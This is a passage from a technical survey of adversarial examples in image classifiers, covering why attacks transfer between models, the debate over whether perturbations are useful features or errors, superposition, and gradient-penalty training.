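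With changes of length 5, an average of 44.28 directions per picture fooled one fully connected MNIST network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks. An average of 15.18 directions fooled the first, and only 2.24 of these also fooled the second.

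The changes in these experiments were large. In another pair of fully connected networks, a picture had to move an average of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to reach the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the first's. A change of length 5 goes well past both boundaries. These distances also help explain why the enlarged changes of Szegedy and colleagues transferred so much better than the smallest ones.

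When the second network was adversarially trained with the methods of the time, the average distance between the boundaries rose only to 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such defences mostly damage the gradient information attackers use and leave the boundary in roughly the same place. If so, a smaller gradient is not evidence that a network has lost the weaknesses it shares with others.

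Their most direct evidence of a shared cause comes from an attack that uses no model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, took the difference between the averages, and shifted every digit a distance of 4 towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. An average over thousands of digits hardly depends on which digits are in the sample, so quirks of the sample cannot explain these errors. But the shifted digits sometimes show a faint "ghost" of the other digit, so the attack demonstrates a coarse weakness that the models share and does not explain why changes too small to see cause errors.

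### Separating size from direction

Whether an attack transfers depends on the length of the second model's gradient and on the angle between the two gradients. Suppose an attacker takes a step of length ε along the loss gradient of model A. By the straight-line approximation, the loss of model B rises by about

ε · cos θ · ‖g_B‖

where g_B is B's loss gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of A's gradient does not matter, because the attacker uses only its direction.

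If an attack takes a step of length ε = 0.5 and model B's gradient has length 2, a direct attack on B raises its loss by 1. If the cosine between A's and B's gradients is 0.3, an attack on A raises B's loss by 0.3. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, typically have a cosine of about ±0.018, so a step in an unrelated direction would change B's loss by about 0.018 and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. Without some alignment, B's gradient would have to be about 17 times longer to have the same effect, so large gradients alone cannot explain transfer at ordinary gradient sizes.

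The formula also explains why one network can be easier to fool with examples from another than the other way round. The angle between their gradients is the same in both directions, but the lengths of the gradients may differ. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) use such differences to explain this asymmetry in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*.

A fairly small cosine can be enough for transfer, so most of each gradient may still be specific to its model. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part shared by both models and a private part. If the private parts are equally long and orthogonal to each other and to the shared part, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared gradient length. Adam and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.209 between pairs of small convolutional networks trained on the same MNIST digits from different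 random starting weights. Under these assumptions, about four fifths of the squared gradient length was private to each network.

### How overfitting changes the direction

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same formula and tested it on models trained on separate data. They trained each target model on 5,900 pictures of the digits 8 and 9 and the attacker's model on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each type of model, they compared a weakly regularized version with a strongly regularized one.

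They measured three factors: the size of the target's input gradients, the cosine between the two models' gradients, and how much the loss of the attacker's model varied from one training sample to another. If that loss varies a lot, an attacker who tries to maximize it may stop at a local maximum that exists only in that model.

The table shows the error rate under a direct attack with changes of length 1, and the average cosine between the gradients of two models of the same kind trained on separate data. Each cell gives the figure for the weakly regularized version first, then the strongly regularized one.

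| Type of model | Errors under direct attack | Cosine between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96%, 19% | 0.14, 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 89%, 60% | 0.25, 0.51 |
| Ridge classifier (linear) | 100%, 83% | 0.18, 0.47 |
| SVM with curved boundary | 17%, 10% | 0.67, 0.87 |
| Neural network | 31%, 21% | 0.65, 0.80 |

Demontis and colleagues found that, for every type of model they tested, stronger regularization made the model harder to attack and made the gradients of separately trained models more similar. The strongly regularized versions also had smaller gradients. They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model, and indeed the model with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

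The linear SVM is the clearest case because its training involves no random starting weights, so any difference between two copies comes from their training samples. With weak regularization the cosine was 0.14, which on the simple picture above means that about 86% of the squared gradient was specific to the sample. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and the weakly regularized SVM was also very vulnerable to direct attack. Its ordinary test error was only slightly higher, at about 3% compared with about 2% for the strongly regularized SVM.

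Another comparison supports dividing the gradient into common and private parts. If the division is right, the cosine between the gradients of a weakly and a strongly regularized SVM should be about √(0.14 × 0.88), or 0.35. Demontis and colleagues measured 0.35 and 0.32, depending on which SVM was the target.

The SVMs also show how the two parts affect transfer. With changes of length 2, a direct attack always fooled the overfitted, weakly regularized SVM. Examples made against another weakly regularized SVM, trained on separate data, fooled it only 27% of the time, because they mostly exploited errors specific to that other model. Examples made against a strongly regularized SVM fooled it 80% of the time. The strongly regularized SVM had few errors of its own, so an attack on it followed the common direction, to which the overfitted SVM was also sensitive.

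A high rate of transfer shows that two gradients have a common part, but the private part may still account for most of their size. In the neural networks, which had two hidden layers of 50 units, the cosine of 0.65 without regularization suggests that the common part was larger. The private part in these networks may come from random starting weights as well as from the sample. Gradients may also agree less on tasks harder than telling 8s from 9s, which simple models do well.

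### Where transfer fails

Accurate but fragile models trained for the same task need not share adversarial examples, so the task alone does not determine their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic classifier. When they trained both on the 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The quadratic classifier could learn this rule by multiplying the two pixels, but the linear one could not. Both classifiers remained fragile, but the attack that worked on each had no effect on the other.

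Adam and colleagues obtained a similar separation on unaltered digits by training two networks together with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients. The average cosine on test pictures dropped from 0.209 to 0.002, while test accuracy fell only from about 99.1% to 98.9%. In another version, they made the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.91, and accuracy was about 98%. Networks can therefore classify these digits almost as accurately without aligned gradients, although ordinary training tends to align them.

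Transfer also depends on the type of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which studied networks trained on ImageNet photographs, found that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through adversarial training were also less likely to transfer. One possible reason is that a stronger attack adapts to details of the network it targets.

Adversarial examples can also transfer between models that have not learned the same thing. In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, misclassified about half of the altered digits whichever model the attack had targeted. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Almost any change spread over the whole picture would cross such a threshold. The forests were much more robust on a set of Android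 apps, where the attack could alter only a few features. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes another special case, in which examples transfer early in training for reasons that matter mainly at that stage.

Most of these measurements come from small classifiers of handwritten digits, built between 2013 and 2019. They establish that gradients can have a common part, but they don't establish how large it is in models from 2025 and 2026.

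### Shared data, shared methods and shared bugs

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, reject the premise that overfitting should differ between models. They suspect that thinking of overfitting as random led researchers to take transfer as evidence against it. They think large models will overfit in the same way if they are trained on the same dataset with the same optimization procedure.

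In the experiment with the two halves of MNIST, transfer was 96–98% between networks trained on the same half and 22–50% between networks trained on different halves, so shared data probably did produce shared overfitting. This could also explain some of the transfer in the many demonstrations that used a single training set, including the group of twelve networks. But overfitting to shared data cannot explain why enlarged changes still transferred between the halves, where they caused errors at roughly ten times the rate of random noise.

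The networks trained on different halves still shared an optimization procedure and a type of unit. Demontis and colleagues varied the method as well as the data. They trained a strongly regularized linear SVM and a regularized neural network on separate pictures, and the two models' gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The methods have little in common, so the agreement most likely comes from what the two sets of pictures share.

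Galloway and colleagues could reply that both sets came from the same collection. They argue that training and test pictures are often so similar that good test accuracy overstates how well a model generalizes, and that a network may rely on surface statistics that hold only within a narrow collection. Splitting MNIST in two cannot rule this out, because both halves share those statistics. However, relying on a pattern that holds for new data from the same source is not overfitting under the standard definition, and it would not produce a generalization gap. Their objection is therefore about how networks behave on data from other sources.

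A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* questions the comparison with computer programs. In Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, different people often seem to write the same bug. A puzzle may contain a trap that catches many programmers, so a behavior shared by many programs can still be a bug. Another commenter points out that whether two programs share a bug depends on what counts as the same bug. For classifiers, one reasonable standard is giving the same wrong digit, which the deep network and the linear classifier often did.

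The commenter's point shows that shared behaviour need not be correct, but it does not refute the argument about samples. When many programmers write the same bug, it comes from the puzzle and common programming habits, not from an accident that happened to one of them. Similarly, models trained on separate data could share a systematic error that does not come from the peculiarities of either sample. Transfer does not show whether the models share such an error or a non-robust feature, which would help them classify new pictures correctly.

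## Experiments on whether adversarial perturbations are useful patterns or errors

Researchers can find out what perturbations contain by training a new network on perturbed pictures and testing it on clean ones. If the perturbations contain only the attacked network's errors, the new network may learn those errors, but they will not help it classify clean pictures. If the perturbations contain patterns that predict the category, the new network should do better than chance on clean pictures, even when every label in its training set looks wrong to a person.

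In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment and found that the new networks did far better than chance. Other researchers replied that one network's errors can also produce adversarial examples. Since 2025, two papers have developed a further explanation, based on how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

### Why an accurate classifier would use fragile features

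Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture into a single number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = 1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is non-robust if making the most harmful change to each picture, within a set limit, brings that average below zero. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) extends the definition to more than two classes by using the feature's output for the correct class.

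Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple problem in which two classes follow Gaussian distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. When the measurements vary independently, each weight is the corresponding entry of μ divided by that measurement's variance. The classifier therefore relies heavily on a measurement whose average differs only slightly between the classes if it varies very little within each class.

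Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the best weights, 1 and 40, the classifier is right about 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% if it uses only the first measurement. But if an attacker shifts the second measurement by 0.2 towards the wrong class, accuracy drops from 98.7% to about 9%.

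The gradient of the logit is about 40 times longer than it would be without the faint measurement. These weights are the best ones for the whole distribution and do not depend on any sample, so accuracy can require a large gradient even without overfitting.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it. For each training picture, they chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to change the picture until the network gave that class. Each change had a length of at most 0.5, or about 0.9% of the pixel range per entry if spread evenly. They then labelled the altered picture with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures and labels and tested it on the original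 test set.

In one version, each target class was chosen at random, so the visible content of a picture had almost no connection with its label. A network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

In the other version they always moved a picture to the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". This is a harder test, because a network that learns from the visible content will call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

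Patterns that held only in the training sample could not have helped on these test pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks also scored 55% with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling, so the results do not come from tuning to the original test set.

On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. These scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories are dog breeds or similar animals. If the test set keeps ImageNet's balance, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

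The experiment shows that perturbations contain useful patterns, but not how much of each perturbation consists of them. The new network may also have learned the attacked network's errors, since these predict the labels in the altered training set just as well as the useful patterns do. Such errors don't help classify clean pictures, so test accuracy can't show whether the new network learned them. The result is therefore consistent with the small cosines between the gradients of separately trained networks, which suggest that much of a gradient can be specific to one model.

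### Could visible features explain the result?

An attack can slightly change robust features as well as fragile ones. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random relabelling, half of the pictures under each label are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 for both labels before the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn from this small difference and then do well on clean pictures, where the feature is much stronger.

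Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from leakage. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from another linear classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. With randomly relabelled training pictures, it scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so leakage could explain part of the 63.3%. A nonlinear classifier might learn more from leakage. Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the score for the ImageNet photographs.

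Fixed relabelling prevents the problem. In the example, every picture labelled "cat" now shows a dog, and the attack only moves its robust feature from −1 to −0.9, so it still indicates the wrong label. After fixed relabelling, Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on clean pictures, which is below chance.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar check by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change within the limit, so the resulting perturbations should contain few fragile patterns. Networks trained on these perturbations scored 25.2% with random relabelling, close to Goh's figure, and 5.8% with fixed relabelling. In the fixed version, the network gave 65.5% of the test pictures the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, as one would expect if it had learned from visible content. The network trained on perturbations from the ordinary model gave the shifted label only 16.2%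 of the time and the correct one 43.7% of the time. This is strong evidence that it learned to classify clean pictures from the perturbations rather than from traces of visible features.

The fixed version also helps with a weakness in the definition. A feature could count as useful and non-robust because it combines a robust part that predicts the label with a fragile part that predicts nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the fragile part. A new network would then attach the robust part to the wrong label and fail on clean pictures, but the network in the experiment did not fail on them.

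### Removing fragile features from the data

If networks are vulnerable because the data contain fragile features, removing those features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried removing them using an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they altered another picture, chosen at random, until it produced nearly the same activity in that network's last hidden layer, and gave it the training picture's label. The features that the adversarially trained network ignored came from the random picture, so they had no consistent connection with the label.

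A new network trained on these pictures by ordinary methods had an accuracy of 85.4% on clean test pictures. Under attack with changes of length 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original data. The researchers also built a dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. A new network trained on that dataset reached 87.7% on clean pictures but only 0.8% under the same attack.

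So how fragile ordinary training makes a network depends on the dataset. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, which scored 82.5% under that attack. Ilyas and colleagues could only approximately remove the fragile features, because they had no list of the features in a photograph.

### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. He trained one network on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. He then looked for changes that would fool the target but not the others, by minimising

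L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the target network, fᵢ are the other ten, x′ is the altered picture, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The sum is small only if the target network gives the wrong class while the other networks give the correct one.

The attack fooled the target network on about 99% of pictures but almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these pictures. In the table, the shifted labels are those a network would give if it learned from the visible content of its training pictures.

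| Attack and limit on the change | Fools a fresh network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per entry | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 per entry | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, total length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues would have found the same result if all perturbations were one network's errors.

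The design of the attack partly guarantees this outcome. Nakkiran pushed the ten other networks towards the correct class, which probably strengthened any useful patterns for that class and cancelled those for the target class. His result shows that a network can be fooled without useful patterns for the wrong class, but not that most ordinary attacks work this way. He also allowed changes up to five times as large as in the original experiment. He reports that a similar method works well for smaller changes but gives no figures.

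The attack also does not show that the errors came from overfitting to the training sample. All the networks were trained on the same pictures, so the errors specific to each network may come from their different starting weights instead.

### A task with no fragile features

Nakkiran's other experiment does involve overfitting. He made all-black and all-white pictures the size of CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values near −1 or 1. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran argues that this task has no useful non-robust features by any reasonable definition.

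He trained a standard image network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

Both label noise and pixel noise are necessary in Nakkiran's task, because the network can memorise wrong labels only if pixel noise lets it tell the pictures apart. The same was true of Sanyal and colleagues' copies of two digits. Nakkiran's task is the clearest example of memorised label noise creating vulnerability without useful fragile features, and its results agree with those of the experiments that corrupted the labels of real images.

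### What Ilyas and colleagues concede

Engstrom and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, accept both of Nakkiran's results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting a network's errors will not remove the whole problem. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing, which supports their explanation of transfer.

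They had found a similar connection between transfer and learning. They trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures and measured each one's accuracy on clean data. They compared this with how often attacks designed for the original network also fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often. Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the same trend.

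Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. The old network assigns every altered picture to its target class, so the new network trains on the old network's answers. A good copy would do well on clean pictures because the original did. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It must be learning the same features, and these would help on clean pictures only if they were useful.

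In Nakkiran's experiment, the target network also gave the target class to nearly all the altered pictures, yet new networks trained on them scored below 3% on clean data. This is a further reason to doubt that copying the old network's answers is enough to teach a new network to classify clean pictures. The altered pictures must also contain something useful to learn.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes from the evidence for useful features that sensitivity to adversarial examples is not just a result of overfitting to one training set. The conclusion is fair for ordinary attacks, but the black and white pictures show that overfitting alone can cause this sensitivity.

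### Errors that remain despite abundant data

Rare errors can make a network vulnerable even when it has plenty of data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Measuring each point's distance from the centre is enough to solve the task perfectly.

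One network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million different points and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers searched for errors by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. This is very close for this task, since the nearest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

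The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if a classifier's errors all sit together in a cap around one pole, the edge of the cap is close to the equator and therefore close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, however a classifier arranges its errors, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three architectures on different amounts of data and found that all came close to this limit whenever they made enough errors to measure.

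A simpler network shows where such errors can come from. It computes a weighted sum of squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all the weights lie between 0.59 and 1. The network learned weights in this range when trained on unlimited fresh data. When it was trained on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 weights fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

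The wrong weights rarely cause errors because a random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the sum depends mainly on the average weight. A weight of 1.5 causes an error only for a point that lies mostly along that weight's direction. An attacker can search for such a point, but random testing will almost never find one.

Limited data therefore caused the flaws in the simpler network, although no ordinary test would have revealed overfitting. The network trained on 50 million points shows that more data may not be enough for other networks. Training can even introduce flaws. When the researchers started training the simpler network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss on new points kept falling.

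These errors can be avoided on this data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses distances between points to separate the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. It works because points on the inner sphere are closer together than points on the outer sphere.

Photographs and handwritten digits also have a different geometry from spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone did not force it to be so vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical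 adversarial examples.

### Overlapping features

A network can also become sensitive because of how it stores features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlaps cause few problems on ordinary inputs if only a few features are present at a time. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can exploit these overlaps by slightly activating many features that overlap with the one under attack.

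An idealised network might store 100 features as directions of length 1, spread evenly through 20 dimensions, and recover each feature by projecting onto its direction. Changing one feature changes the recovered value of another in proportion to the cosine between their directions, which is typically about 0.2 in size. The squared sensitivities of one recovered value to all 100 features add up to 100/20 = 5, of which the feature itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4. The gradient therefore has length √5, or about 2.2, whereas it would be 1 if every feature had its own dimension. As in the Gaussian example, the gradient is larger without any overfitting.

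Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks packed in more features when the features were rarer, and attacks then caused more damage. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With attacks designed for these networks, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99.

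Changing how often features appear changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have made the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, since fewer of their units would be active. They also intervened in the other direction by training the networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples, which reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Some of these networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features seems to matter too.

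Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image network, adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

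Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the activity of a robust network might instead vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if the network's features overlapped just as much.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked pictures. In the last of ResNet18's four main stages, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features. However, the one-step sign method raised it only to 128, and attacked pictures might activate extra features simply because they are unlike the pictures used to train the autoencoder.

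### Why robust training might reduce superposition

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network lose its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

Elimadi tested this on the same kind of small network, using 100 features whose robustness he set in advance. He multiplied 30 of them by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels, where features were present 12% and 10% of the time.

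The match is perfect, but the experiment's design makes that likely. The attacker could make changes of up to 10% of the average input's length, which is roughly 0.9 when features are present 10% of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could swamp any weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring it. The network also has no labels to predict, since it only has to reconstruct the features. Elimadi acknowledges that this approximates what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a non-robust feature. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it operates in image classifiers.

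### Whether superposition competes with useful features

The two explanations are compatible if the overlapping features are useful. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment by suggesting that perturbations encode combinations of useful parts of the network that interfere with one another. Superposition would then describe how a network stores the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

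But overlaps could also be specific to one network. A new network that arranged its features differently would then learn nothing useful from the perturbations, as happened with Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. Neither superposition study trains a new network on perturbations that exploit known overlaps. Doing so would help to show how often each case occurs.

Useful features and superposition can also each make a model vulnerable without the other. The Gaussian classifier is vulnerable because of its useful features, and it has no superposition because its two measurements have separate dimensions. The small networks of Gorton and Lewis are vulnerable because their features overlap, although none of those features predicts a label.

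Elimadi's proposal also weakens part of the evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. If adversarial training removes fragile features and superposition falls as a result, the drop in superposition may not be what makes the network robust. The ResNet18 results would then fit the feature explanation equally well. The main remaining evidence that superposition itself causes vulnerability comes from experiments on small networks that varied how often features appear. Superposition is a plausible cause of some adversarial examples, but how many it causes in real classifiers is unknown.

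The table compares the experimental outcomes with what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause of adversarial examples.

| Experiment | Sample-specific error | Useful non-robust features | Superposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures with fixed relabelling, test on clean ones | At or below chance (10%) | Above chance | Above chance only if networks share useful overlaps | 43.7% correct |
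| Attack one network while keeping others correct | Possible if the errors differ between networks | Difficult, because networks share the features | Possible if the overlaps differ between networks | About 99% success on the target, under 2% transfer |
| Fit 10% label noise on black and white pictures | Vulnerable after fitting the noise | Not vulnerable | No clear prediction | Vulnerable to changes of 0.01 per pixel |
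| Train on abundant data from two spheres | Errors disappear as data increase | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Errors disappeared in the simpler network but remained in the standard one |
| Increase superposition in small networks | No change | No change unless the features become more fragile | Vulnerability rises | Vulnerability rose, with one dip |
| Adversarially train small networks on features of known type | No clear prediction | Network drops the fragile features | Fewer features per dimension | Network dropped all 70 weak features, and superposition fell |

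## What happens to overfitting when gradients are penalised

If overfitting makes input gradients large, keeping them small during training might also prevent overfitting. Researchers have tested this by adding a gradient penalty to the training loss, a term that grows with the size of the input gradients. These experiments test the idea more directly than surveys of trained networks do, because the experimenter sets out to change the gradients.

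A gradient penalty can reduce the generalization gap, raise test accuracy, and make a model more robust to adversarial examples. These effects are easy to confuse, but a penalty can produce one without the others, so the claim that gradient penalties "improve generalization" is unclear unless we know which effect the experimenters measured.

### The penalised loss

Drucker and LeCun called their method of the early 1990s double backpropagation. They used a squared-error loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write the same method for cross-entropy. For each training example, the network minimises

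L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalising the input gradient is called double backpropagation because it requires two backward passes. Ordinary training runs the network forwards to get the loss, then applies the chain rule backwards to find how the loss depends on each weight. Continuing backwards to the pixels gives the input gradient. Since the penalty depends on this gradient, a second backward pass must differentiate the gradient with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this slightly more than doubled the training time.

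For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the penalty on a positive example is λ(1 − p)²‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the weights, which makes the logit less steep, or by bringing p closer to 1, which requires larger weights and so makes the logit steeper.

When some training labels are wrong, a gradient penalty can add to the pressure to fit them. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network still predicts "dog", the loss gradient at that picture is large. Confidently predicting "cat" would shrink the gradient almost to zero and so reduce the penalty. Whether this effect is ever strong enough to matter is an empirical question.

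A Jacobian penalty replaces ‖∇ₓL‖² with the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its input. If the outputs are logits, a confident prediction no longer makes a steep slope look small. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) similarly recommends logits over probabilities because the softmax flattens the probabilities, which weakens the training signal. In a network with a single linear layer, the logit Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights.

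Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Varga and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the logits by random numbers, adding them up and differentiating the sum. With suitable scaling, the squared length of this gradient equals the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm on average. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) found that one random sum per picture worked almost as well as the exact calculation, and that training a small MNIST network this way took only about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

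### Input noise and weight gradients

Adding random noise to the training pictures has a similar effect to a gradient penalty, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995. Take a network with one output f and a squared-error loss, and add independent noise of standard deviation τ to every entry of x. For small τ, the average loss over the noise is approximately

(f(x) − y)² + τ²‖∇f(x)‖² + τ²(f(x) − y)·Δf(x)

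where y is the label and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each entry. The last term averages out to almost nothing if f(x) is close to the average label for inputs like x. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of strength τ². If τ is 0.1 and the gradient has length 2, for example, the noise adds 0.04 to the expected loss. Larger noise also tests the function further from each picture, where the approximation fails.

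Penalties on the gradient with respect to the weights differ from penalties on the input gradient, although they sometimes have the same name. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, analyses weight decay, input noise and a "Jacobian" penalty, which limits how much the output changes when the network's inner weights change. Ma and Ying's argument links sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input, but only through the size of the first layer's weights and of the input, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

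### How a penalty can narrow the gap by itself

As the penalty weight λ grows without limit, the function that minimises the loss is one that ignores its input. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 10% on both the training and test data. This function is useless, although its generalisation gap is zero and no attack can change its answer. Penalties of realistic strength can have a milder version of this effect.

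The clearest example comes from Sokolić and colleagues, who tested Jacobian penalties after deriving a bound based on margins and Jacobians. They trained an 18-layer residual network on low-resolution ImageNet photographs. To save computation, they penalised the derivative of one randomly chosen output with respect to the input of each layer, which only approximates a penalty on the input gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

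| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.82 | 28.29 | 61.53 |
| Penalty | 59.52 | 35.69 | 23.83 |
| Data augmentation | 59.89 | 46.75 | 13.14 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 59.54 | 47.51 | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the penalty narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 37.7 points. Test accuracy rose by 7.4 points, and training accuracy fell by 30.3 points. The change in the gap is therefore about five times as large as the improvement on new pictures.

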